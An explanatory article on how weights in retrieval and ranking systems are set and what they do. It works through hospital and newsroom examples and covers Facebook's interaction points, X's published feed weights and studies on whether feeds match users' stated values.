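# Setting the weights in AI retrieval and ranking: turning stakeholders' values into numbers, and who decides them

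## How a weighted ranking works

A ranking system selects a few items from a large collection, such as web pages, videos, posts or document passages, and puts them in order for a person or another program to use. Many of these systems score every item on several properties, multiply each score by a weight that sets how much that property counts, and add up the results. A system may have only two or three weights, and changing one can alter what millions of people see or which documents an AI model reads before it answers a question.

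### From a large collection to a short list

Google teaches software developers a common three-stage design for recommendation systems. The first stage gathers candidates, the items that the system may show or use. A collection can hold billions of items, too many to examine closely for each request, so a fast and fairly crude method selects a small subset. On YouTube, this stage cuts billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. Several methods can run side by side, each producing its own candidates.

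In the second stage, a slower and more precise model scores and sorts the candidates, and roughly the top ten go forward. The weights have most of their effect at this stage. The third stage makes final adjustments, such as dropping items the user has explicitly disliked, moving fresher material up, or varying a repetitive list. Google calls this last stage re-ranking, but people who build document retrieval for language models use that word for the second stage.

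A weight can affect only the documents that the first stage finds. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a small medical search system that fetched the fifteen documents closest in meaning to each query, re-sorted them taking source reliability into account, and returned five. A document ranked sixteenth for closeness could not be returned, however reliable its source.

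### Search, feeds and language models

Web search is the oldest familiar case. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* lists the factors the company scores, including the words of the query, the relevance and usability of pages, the expertise of sources and the user's location. According to Google, the weight on each factor varies with the query. Freshness counts for more when someone searches for current news than when they look up a definition.

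Social media feeds mostly score posts by what the user is likely to do. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) cites leaked TikTok documents in which the ranking formula multiplies each of four predictions by a weight and adds the results. The predictions are the probability of a like, the probability of a comment, the expected playing time and the probability that the user plays the video at all. Likes, comments and viewing time are engagement signals, which are user actions that a system predicts or counts. X, formerly Twitter, has published its weights. Feeds can also be ranked by other attributes. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) had a language model label posts for the human values they express, such as caring or achievement, and ranked each feed by those labels multiplied by weights that reflected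 the user's own priorities.

The newest large use is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A language model's training data ends at a fixed date and doesn't include sources such as a hospital's internal files or yesterday's news. When the model lacks the information a question requires, it tends to make up an answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAG addresses this problem. Before any questions arrive, a program splits the documents into passages and indexes them. For each question, the system searches the index, ranks the passages it finds, and puts the best ones in the model's prompt along with the question. The model then generates an answer from both. In newer "agentic" versions, the model also controls whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, but the underlying stages are the same.

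Order matters here because someone reading a RAG answer may never see the ranked list, whereas someone using a search engine can scroll down to the ninth link. The model cannot make up for a bad ranking by reading everything, because, as Tang and colleagues note, models use long inputs poorly.

Two ways of matching a passage to a question are common. One counts shared words. The other compares embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network produces to represent meaning. A system that runs both needs weights to combine them. OpenAI's documentation for developers, in OpenAI's *Retrieval*, scores three sentences against the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 gets 0% on shared words and 65% on meaning. One naming Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon gets 27% and 43%. One about eating a delicious moon cake gets 40% and 28%.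 With equal weights of 0.5, the totals are 0.325 for the landing, 0.35 for Armstrong and 0.34 for the cake, so the only sentence that answers the question comes last. Put 0.7 on meaning and 0.3 on words and it comes first with 0.455, while the cake falls to 0.316. (OpenAI's tool combines positions in the two lists, not these percentages, so the sums show only the principle.)

Many RAG systems score only one attribute, so they have nothing to weigh it against. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon point out that the standard design ranks documents only by how close their meaning is to the query, so a clinical guideline gets no advantage over an AI-generated post on the same topic.

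AI agents also use weighted rankings to retrieve their own memories. *Generative Agents* (2023), a project that simulated people with language models, logged each character's experiences. It retrieved memories using a weighted combination of how recently the agent had accessed a memory, how important the memory was and how relevant it was to the present situation. A system can also generate several draft answers to one question, score each for, say, accuracy, clarity and length, and show the user the draft with the highest total.

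### The weighted sum

In all these cases the calculation has the same form:

total = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + … , with one term for each attribute.

The system scores each candidate on a set of properties, called attributes. It multiplies each score by the attribute's weight, adds the results, and sorts the candidates by their totals. A system can instead multiply the scores together or reject any candidate that scores below a minimum, but the weighted sum is the usual starting point.

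Suppose a search about a new treatment returns four sources, each scored from 0 to 1 on relevance, reliability and recency. Two clients use the system, a hospital and a newsroom. Each has its own weight profile, the set of weights the system applies for that client. The hospital's profile is 0.3 for relevance, 0.6 for reliability and 0.1 for recency. The newsroom's is 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5.

| Source | Relevance | Reliability | Recency | Hospital total | Newsroom total |
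|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, systematic review | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| B, news report | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| C, preprint | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| D, official guidance | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

The review's hospital total, for instance, is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.21 + 0.57 + 0.03 = 0.81. The hospital sees the review first, then the guidance, the news report and the preprint. The newsroom sees the news report first, then the preprint, the guidance and the review. Each source has the same scores in both columns, so the orders differ only because the weights do.

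Weights are easiest to understand as rates of exchange. At the hospital, reliability counts six times as much as recency, so a source that loses 0.1 on reliability needs 0.6 more on recency to keep the same total. In the newsroom, it would need only 0.04 more. Only the ratios between weights affect the order, so doubling all three weights doubles every total but leaves the ranking unchanged. The weights in each profile add up to 1 to keep the totals between 0 and 1.

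The order can also change between two sets of weights in ways that are hard to guess from the rankings at either end. If relevance stays at 0.3 and weight moves gradually from recency to reliability, the news report ranks first until reliability's weight reaches 0.425. The official guidance then ranks first until about 0.51, although neither client's profile puts it first, and above that the review ranks first.

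### Effective weight

An attribute's effect on the ranking depends on both its weight and how much the candidates' scores on it differ. If every candidate scores between 0.90 and 0.95 on reliability, a weight of 0.6 can shift their totals relative to one another by at most 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. Recency, with a weight of only 0.1 but scores from 0.3 to 1.0, can shift them by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The effective weight of an attribute is its weight times the spread of its scores, which is the highest score among the candidates minus the lowest.

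The four sources have spreads of 0.3 on relevance, 0.55 on reliability and 0.7 on recency. Multiplying these by the hospital's weights gives effective weights of 0.09, 0.33 and 0.07. The hospital's profile gives relevance three times the weight of recency, but the two matter almost equally in ranking these sources. In the newsroom's profile, relevance has a larger weight than reliability (0.3 against 0.2) but a smaller effective weight (0.09 against 0.11).

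Limited experimental evidence suggests that spread matters. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave each type of source a reliability value by hand, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work down to 0.30 for AI-generated text, and multiplied each document's closeness score by it. With closeness scores alone, half of the top five results were relevant. Adding reliability values narrowed to a range of 0.25 raised the share only to 55%. The original range of 0.65 raised it to 80%, and widening the range to 0.89 brought no further gain. The test used only four queries on a collection of 120 documents, and the system multiplied the scores, whereas a weighted sum adds them. The researchers also judged relevance by topic alone, so the gain depended on the relevant documents in that collection tending to come from the more reliable types of source.

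The spread of the scores can change even when nobody changes the weights. *Tuning Reciprocal Rank Fusion in Agent Retrieval*, a guide on Google's developer forum, warns against adding raw meaning scores to raw keyword scores because new documents or a change to the index shift the range of the scores, and weights that used to work stop working.

Engineers often rescale scores before weighting them, which also changes the spread. *Generative Agents* rescaled each attribute so that the lowest candidate scored 0 and the highest scored 1. The spread is then 1, and the effective weight equals the assigned weight. The drawback is that if the original scores range only from 0.90 to 0.95, that trivial difference becomes the largest possible.

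Google Cloud's *Customize search results ranking* contains an error in its example of another rescaling method. The document explains how an operator, the organisation that runs a system and can change its weights, can write a ranking formula for its own search service. In the example, a user searches for a luxury, pet-friendly hotel near the airport with a rooftop pool. Ranking by meaning alone puts Hotel A first, although it allows no pets. The suggested formula replaces each score with 1 ÷ (32 + position), counting positions from zero, then applies weights of 0.4 to meaning, 0.3 to keywords and 0.8 to closeness to the airport. According to the documentation, Hotel D, which takes pets and is 1 km from the airport, then ranks above Hotel A, which is 5 km away.

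The formula actually puts Hotel A first, with 0.0461 to Hotel D's 0.0459. The published totals, 0.0488 for Hotel A and 0.0489 for Hotel D, are higher than any hotel could score, since the weights add up to 1.5 and first place on every ranking would give 1.5 ÷ 32, or 0.0469. Even with a weight of 0.8, coming first on distance gains Hotel D less than it loses by trailing Hotel A by one place on meaning and two on keywords, because first place is worth 1/32 and second place 1/33. The formula also has no separate score for pets.

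### Hand-set and learned weights

Engineers also call the numbers inside a neural network weights, which causes confusion. Tang and colleagues use the word both ways, writing that retraining a model "needs the weights" and that someone has to decide how to weight the two in a system that matches on both words and meaning. The arithmetic is similar, since a network also multiplies inputs by numbers and adds the products, layer after layer. But a large language model has billions of these numbers, and nobody picks them one by one. A training program adjusts them all, over a vast number of examples, to reduce the model's errors. As a rule, no single one has a meaning that a person could state. The hospital's 0.6 for reliability does have such a meaning, so a librarian could object to it in a meeting and somebody could change it that afternoon.

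Learned and hand-set weights usually work together. A relevance score of 0.7 may well come from a neural network, whose learned weights determine what counts as relevant. The hand-set weight then determines only how much that score affects the ranking.

"Hand-set" is also a loose term. Google Cloud offers a program that takes a set of queries with their correct results and finds a suitable formula, which the operator can then read and edit. HJ Kim, a Google engineer, told lawyers and an expert witness in the antitrust case against the company that almost all of its search signals are "hand-crafted", apart from those that rely on language models. According to notes of that conversation in the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Google seldom picks the numbers by judgement alone. For most signals, it fits a curve to data that include clicks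 and human raters' judgements. Kim said Google hand-crafts signals so that engineers know what to fix when something breaks.

Milli and colleagues report that employees typically choose the weights in recommendation systems, drawing on surveys, their own judgement and A/B tests, which show different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. They found few guidelines for this choice. Some weights are little more than placeholders. In the released code of *Generative Agents*, the weights for recency, importance and relevance were all 1, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), and most retrieval-based agent memories still use the scheme. *AURA* (2026), an agent with the same three attributes, weights recency at 0.3, importance at 0.4 and relevance at 0.3 unless someone changes them.

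Fitting the weights to data still leaves people with a choice, because somebody has to select the queries and mark the correct results, and the hospital's doctors would mark different results from the newsroom's editors. Whoever is responsible for a ranking therefore has to decide how to arrive at the weights and who should have the authority to set them.

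## What the weights made Facebook and X do

Operators usually say what a ranking system is for, such as informing people or bringing friends closer together, but its weights can push it towards something else. This possibility underlies the strong claim that the weights are in practice the system's alignment, meaning the goals it pursues regardless of what its operators say. If so, changing the weights should change what the system does, and anyone who knows the weights should be able to tell what it favours. The evidence from Facebook and X is unusually good because Facebook's internal documents leaked and X published its code.

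### Facebook's points for interaction

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave the company's product managers a new goal. Until then they had worked on showing people relevant posts, and now they were to get friends and relatives to interact more. Zuckerberg cited research showing that passively consuming media was worse for well-being than interacting with other people, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

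The leaked documents contain a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Facebook responded by arranging its News Feed to produce as much interaction as possible, measured by a score called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like was worth one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth five, and a significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP was worth 30. Multipliers raised or lowered the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

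On these points, before any multipliers, a photo with 200 likes scores 200 and a quarrel with seven significant comments scores 210. The list doesn't distinguish friendly comments from hostile ones. In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook about the result. A BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on self-care and animals had trouble spreading.

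Peretti had a business interest in the complaint, but Facebook's own data scientists came to a similar view. They concluded that the heavy weight on reshared material was amplifying angry voices, and that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Political parties in several countries told Facebook they had turned more negative because of the change, though that is their own account. Some effects were good. According to one memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy and users found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

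Most of this evidence shows only that things got worse after the change, but one experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of a single weight. The 2018 formula gave extra credit for "downstream MSI", the comments and shares that a post would probably attract as it passed along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing that credit for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it to other topics. According to Stepanov's memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it reduced MSI by a material amount.

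That decision supports the claim well. Facebook had said the change was for people's well-being, but Zuckerberg protected the score even after the company's researchers had warned that the formula was working against that goal. Management still controlled the weights, which fitted the company's less publicised aim of reviving engagement. By that measure they worked, because the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests, although time on the platform fell, as predicted. The point values would have told a reader in 2018 more about Facebook's priorities than the announcement did.

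Facebook's ranking algorithm gave the "angry", "love", "sad" and "wow" emoji reactions each five times the weight of an ordinary like, according to Washington Post reporting that Nieman Lab (2021) summarised. Posts likely to get these reactions were also more likely to contain misinformation, spam or clickbait. Facebook eventually cut the weight on the angry reaction from five to four, then to one and a half, and finally to zero. At zero, the system can still predict or count angry reactions, but they no longer affect a post's position. Comments from angry readers can still move a post up the feed.

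### The weights X published

Twitter, as X was then called, released much of its ranking code in March 2023, including the weights on ten predicted user actions. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, or 27 times as much, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an independent reading of the code. The probability of negative feedback, such as marking a tweet "not interested", also had a high weight. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* welcomed this because users could improve their feeds by telling the system what they disliked. The institute also pointed out that platforms often adjust these weights, and Twitter had already updated the file listing them once since releasing it.

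X published newer code in January 2026. Its owner, Elon Musk, called this a victory for transparency, but researchers said in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that the release was of little use to anyone trying to understand how X works. A fuller release followed on August 13, with the working weights, the code that filters posts, and the code that trains and runs Phoenix, the model that predicts what each user will do. The Russian technology journalist Antipov (2026) listed the main figures in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of the repository, gives the same weights for likes, replies, copied links and reports.

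| Predicted action | Weight | Compared with a like |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 | 0.1 times |
| Following an external link | 0.2 | 0.4 times |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 | 0.8 times |
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Repost | 1 | 2 times |
| Ordinary share | 2 | 4 times |
| Following the author | 4 | 8 times |
| Reply, quote or direct-message share | 5 each | 10 times |
| Share by copied link | 20 | 40 times |
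| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −62.4 times |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −86.4 times |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −117.6 times |
| Report | −234 | −468 times |

These figures are from mid-August 2026, and X can change them at any time. The weight on a like is the same as in 2023, but the weight on a reply has fallen from 27 times that of a like to 10 times. Replies may not have lost influence, though, because X has also replaced the model whose predictions the weights multiply.

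### Probabilities, not counts

For each viewer, Phoenix estimates the probability that this person will like a post, report it, reply to it and so on. The formula multiplies the weights by those probabilities, not by the number of likes or reports the post has received. X added this explanation to the code on August 14, because people had begun to repeat soon after the release that one report cancels out 468 likes. X's developers also wrote that a report is, on average, more than 1,000 times less likely than a like. Without a very large weight, such a rare event would hardly affect the score.

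Suppose a typical viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, which is 1,000 times smaller. The like term adds 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 to the score, and the report term subtracts 234 × 0.00005 = 0.0117. The report term is therefore about 47% as large as the like term, even though its weight is 468 times as large, and it would be smaller still if reports were rarer.

The report term matters far more for some viewers. If Phoenix predicts a 0.5% chance that one person will report the same post, the formula subtracts 1.17, more than twice what a like predicted with certainty would add. The ratio of 468 is therefore right as an exchange rate between probabilities, since an increase of 0.01 percentage points in the chance of a report cancels an increase of 4.68 points in the chance of a like. A term that changes scores little on average can still have a large effective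 weight if the predicted chances differ enough from post to post.

Viewing time can be one of the stronger influences on ranking even though its weight is tiny. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports a weight of only 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing, but a person can spend many seconds on a post and can like it only once. If the seconds enter the formula without rescaling, a predicted ten seconds adds 0.04 to the post's score, more than the 0.025 added by a 5% chance of a like.

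Inferring X's values from the published weights is therefore harder than it looks, because each weight reflects both how good or bad X considers an action and how often people do it. Muting an author has nearly twice the negative weight of blocking one. That might mean X considers a mute worse, that mutes are rarer, or that X tuned both numbers to get a result it wanted. Separating these explanations would require the average probability of each action as well as its weight.

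The correction also gives people less reason for the common fear of organised reporting, because the formula doesn't deduct 234 points each time somebody reports a post. According to Antipov, X explains in its code comments that a report mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who made it, and that it counts for ranking only if the post had appeared in that person's home feed. A reporting campaign could still have other effects, for instance through moderation.

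### Replies and what people say they value

People reply both to what they like and to what makes them angry, and a system that counts only replies cannot distinguish the two. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined whether X's feed promotes posts that match what its users say they care about. They recruited 715 active users in the United States in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's algorithmic "For You" feed and the posts available from accounts they followed. Participants also stated their priorities among 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed.

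For each participant, the researchers then ranked the values by personal importance and by how strongly the algorithm promoted posts expressing them, and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation was 0.302 for the posts available from followed accounts, so people had mostly chosen accounts that suited them. It was −0.150 for what the algorithm promoted from among those posts, so the feed on average tilted people's selection slightly away from their stated values. The algorithm promoted posts about following rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring and concern for others.

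The gap was much wider for Democrats. Epstein and colleagues also examined participants' activity in the 24 hours after collecting their feeds, and identified replies as a likely cause.

| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Same measure in a repeat study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Posts the users liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
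| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People liked and reposted posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats slightly worse than chance. Replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions, but a high weight can offset that. If all the other interactions had been likes, and replies weighed 27 times as much, replies would supply about two thirds of the weighted total. At the 10 to 1 ratio X published in 2026, they would still supply about 42%. Some of the other interactions were reposts, which weigh more than likes, so the true shares would be somewhat lower. The researchers suggest a loop in which Democrats argue with posts they dislike, the model learns that they reply to such posts, and the feed shows them more.

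The party difference could also arise because X has more right-wing content, or because Democrats are more inclined to engage with what they oppose, Epstein told 404 Media in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The study can't distinguish between these explanations. In the repeat study, the algorithm was slightly aligned with Republicans' values, so the finding that it works against both parties is shaky for Republicans.

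The evidence about replies is also thin. The behavioural data contain 961 interactions with value labels, from 149 people, and about 65 of these (6.8%) are replies. The 27-to-1 ratio comes from the 2023 code, and X may have used a different one in autumn 2024. The researchers did not change any weights to see what happened, and they say their explanation still needs causal testing. *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary by Stanford HAI, which partly funded the work, overstates the finding when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the study, that is true at most of replies, which were far less common than likes and reposts.

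A separate study of Twitter, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, supports the broader finding. Users only slightly preferred tweets from the engagement-ranked timeline to tweets from a chronological one, and they were less likely to prefer the political tweets the algorithm had picked. Yet Twitter's internal tests showed that the ranked timeline kept people on the platform longer. Both studies distinguish what people do from what they say they want, and the weights on engagement signals reward posts only for what people do.

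X had not formally responded to the value study, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, but its former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote on August 18, 2026 that the finding was "no longer true". Bier agreed that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of ragebait (posts that provoke anger to get attention) and said X had known that angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait. Bier wrote that X had given the reply prediction "a 15x boost" on friends' posts the previous month, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

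In the published code, the change is smaller than that. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, raising it to 20, for original posts where the poster and viewer follow each other. Suppose a viewer has a 2% chance of replying to a stranger's infuriating post and a 1% chance of replying to a friend's original post. At a weight of 5, replies contribute 0.10 to the stranger's post and 0.05 to the friend's. The bonus raises the friend's figure to 0.20, which puts that post ahead. The weight on replies to strangers hasn't changed, so angry replies still push strangers' posts up when no friend's post competes with them.

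Bier, who had run the product, blamed a harm on one weighted prediction and said that reweighting it fixed most of the problem. That is unusually direct support for the claim about weights. The size of the improvement is Bier's own claim, though, and in the post as 404 Media quote it, Bier doesn't explain how X identified ragebait or measured the drop.

### Switching the whole feed on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, run without X's cooperation, that tested whether X's feed changes political opinion. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. The 4,965 people who finished the study spent about seven weeks on their assigned feed.

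About a quarter of participants had already been using the chronological feed. Among them, switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved opinions in a conservative direction. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration, inflation and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The shift on a combined index of political attitudes was small, at 0.12 standard deviations. Party identification and hostility towards the other side did not change.

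Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on users who already had it on. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had already changed whom people followed. Users newly exposed to it were more likely to follow conservative political activists, and they would keep seeing those accounts in a chronological feed. The two groups had also chosen different settings before the experiment, so personality differences may explain part of the asymmetry.

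The experiment shows that the algorithm as a whole influenced opinion, but not whether the weights did, because the algorithmic feed differed from the chronological one in several ways at once. It added posts from accounts that users did not follow, hid other posts and reordered the rest. Conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more common in the algorithmic feed and posts from news organisations were 15.5 points less common, but the choice of candidate posts, the predictions or the weights could have caused either difference. An experiment on the weights alone would change nothing else, for example by giving randomly chosen users a lower weight on replies.

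The study also found a shift in political content in chronological feeds, which don't use weights to score posts. Posts by conservative accounts were 9 percentage points, or 60%, more common in the chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks using the algorithmic feed than in those of people who hadn't. The difference came from the accounts that people had started to follow. The estimate is rough because only 599 participants supplied feeds at the end of the study.

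### How far the claim holds

Facebook's tests on downstream MSI showed that changing a weight can change what a feed does, and Bier's account of replies suggests the same. Knowing the weights is much less informative, because several other parts of the system determine what the weights act on.

X's weights apply to Phoenix's predictions, and Phoenix predicts replies without distinguishing angry ones from warm ones, so the formula gives both the same credit. If X split the prediction in two and gave each part the old weight of 5, the ranking would hardly change, but X could then lower the weight on angry replies. Without that split, any weight on replies is a compromise between encouraging conversation and discouraging fights. The predictions can also change as the model learns from users, so the loop that Epstein and colleagues propose could get worse even if X left the weights unchanged.

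The weights also apply only to the candidate posts that the system gathers. X says these are mainly recent posts from accounts the user follows and other posts that Phoenix finds across the platform. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* puts the pool at a few thousand posts, of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the user.

X then adjusts the totals. It multiplies the score of a second post by the same author by 0.625 and a third by 0.4375, down to a minimum of 0.25. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75. The system can also lift one post by a little-known author to around the fifteenth place in the feed, even if its score would have put it much lower, and another step moves similar posts apart. These adjustments use hand-set numbers that reflect priorities as plainly as the weights do. If "weights" is defined broadly enough to include these numbers, more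 of the claim holds, but then the list of predicted actions and their weights is only part of what has to be disclosed.

Filters can override a post's score. X drops duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts before ranking. A separate set of visibility rules decides whether to show a post, put it behind a warning or remove it. These rules apply 26 fewer checks when the user follows the author, so a post can reach the author's followers and be missing from everyone else's feed, regardless of the weights on reports, replies or anything else.

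So the weights are the system's alignment only in a narrow sense. For posts that have passed the filters and received predictions, the weights set the trade-off between goals, such as how much extra risk of a report is acceptable for a better chance of a reply. Facebook's documents show how much that trade-off can matter and why an owner might resist changing it. They also show the limits of the weights. The system scored friendly and hostile comments as the same thing, so no weight on comments could have made the News Feed favour friendly ones.

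## Choosing what to score and how to measure it

Facebook's lack of a score for friendliness is an example of a general problem. A platform may want to keep its users entertained, but *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that this goal doesn't help it decide which post to show a particular person at a particular moment. The operator needs an attribute that the system can score for each candidate. Scores usually come from what users do, what they say when asked, what a language model finds in the text, or how experts rate the source.

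### What users do and what they say

Behaviour is the easiest thing to measure, since every visit produces more of it, and ranking by it keeps people on a platform. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 18 participants, mostly from large platforms and universities. It cites a 2020 experiment that gave some Facebook and Instagram users a roughly chronological feed. Over three months, their time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Workshop participants also reported that effortful or deliberate actions, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, are better than quick ones at predicting whether someone will keep coming back.

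But people engage with posts for many reasons besides valuing them, and a long angry comment takes effort too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis of Facebook and Twitter posts in which people shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own. A small fraction of users also tends to produce most of the engagement, so the data represent the most active people best.

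Asking people avoids some of this. Platforms ask a random sample of users a question about a single post, such as whether it was worth their time. The answers can distinguish between motives that all produce the same like. For example, someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys may care about the awards, the artist or the dress.

But few people answer surveys. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan note in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than watching what users do. Platforms therefore train models to predict the answers people would have given. One platform at the workshop put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, which means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. Weak predictions can still be useful. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added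 predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

Small changes of wording also matter. Cunningham and colleagues report that asking users whether a post angers them often gets significantly different answers from asking whether it would anger others. On five-point scales, nearly everyone chooses 4 or 5, so the attribute varies little and has little effective weight. YouTube once dealt with this by offering five options, four of them favourable, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". An operator can also try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a demotion it already wanted. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

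Unlike surveys, buttons such as "see less like this" are always available, but on most platforms only a few percent of people use them. Newer tools try to make stating a preference easier. *Compass* (2026) lets people say what they want to see more of or avoid while they use a video feed, and adjusts the feed accordingly. In a field study, its feeds contained more of the content people had asked for than a comparison system's, and people spent a larger share of their viewing time on that content. The study had only 15 participants, and a classifier, not the participants, judged which videos matched their requests.

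### Language-model labels and expert ratings

A language model can score a candidate before anyone has seen it, and it can score properties that no button records, such as whether a comment is friendly or hostile. Human readers can do this too, but they are slow and have their own biases. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Smitha Milli and five colleagues collected labels from both readers and GPT-4 for the emotion and hostility in tweets. The two sets of labels led to the same broad conclusions, although GPT-4 was given only the text, without any images or linked pages.

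An accurate label shows that a post expresses a value such as caring, but not that readers want the post or notice when a feed is ranked by that value. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people notice. They showed people two unlabelled feeds of twenty posts side by side, one in Twitter's order and one ranked by a value the person held, and asked which contained more of that value. If people can't tell, the operator's weighting of that value has no visible effect.

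Publishers cannot raise expert ratings simply by provoking readers. Google pays people to rate search results against written guidelines, and Facebook has used outside fact-checkers. But users of X write roughly 400 million posts a day, so experts can rate only a tiny share of them, or else rate whole sources. If they rate whole sources, a careless article gets the good score of the newspaper that published it, and a new blog has no score even if it is careful.

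Short tests can also understate the value of quality ratings. Facebook removed some of the quality scores from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month these people were viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than the comparison group's. Experiments to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues, so a team could have made the wrong decision about either change.

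### Faithfulness, noise and manipulation

An operator with several imperfect measures has to decide how far to trust each. *Choosing the Right Weights*, by Milli and colleagues, models this decision mathematically. In the model, a user would, on reflection, value one of two items more than the other. The system ranks the two by a weighted sum of predicted behaviours, such as clicks and likes. The best weights most often put the item the user would value more first.

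Three properties of each behaviour matter in the model:

- Value-faithfulness is how much more likely the behaviour is on the better item than on the worse one. People click on good and bad items alike, so a click is less faithful than a like.
- Noisiness is the variance of the prediction, meaning how much it would change if the system had learned from a different sample of data. Rare behaviours are usually noisier because there are fewer examples to learn from.
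- Strategy-robustness is how much it costs the people who make the items to manipulate the behaviour, for example with a misleading headline.

If we set manipulation aside for now, the better item's average lead is the sum of each behaviour's weight times its faithfulness. Random errors in the predictions can wipe out this lead, so the important quantity is the lead's size relative to the typical error.

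Raising the weight on a behaviour increases the lead at a constant rate, equal to the behaviour's faithfulness. The variance of the total error grows with the square of the weight, so each further increase adds more variance than the last, in proportion to the weight times the behaviour's own variance. The weights are best when every behaviour adds the same lead for each unit of extra error variance, because otherwise the operator could improve the ranking by moving weight to a behaviour that adds more. Faithfulness divided by (weight × variance) must therefore be equal for all behaviours, so each weight must be proportional to faithfulness divided by variance.

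Suppose a click has a faithfulness of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01, and a like has 0.4 and 0.04. Dividing gives 20 for the click and 10 for the like. The click gets twice the weight although it is only half as faithful. Under the model's assumption that errors follow a bell curve, the results are:

| Click weight : like weight | Better item's average lead | Typical error (standard deviation) | Better item ranks first |
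|---|---|---|---|
| 2 : 1, faithfulness ÷ variance | 0.8 | 0.40 | 97.7% |
| 1 : 1 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 97.1% |
| 1 : 2, faithfulness alone | 1.0 | 0.58 | 95.7% |
| 0 : 1, likes only | 0.4 | 0.28 | 92.1% |

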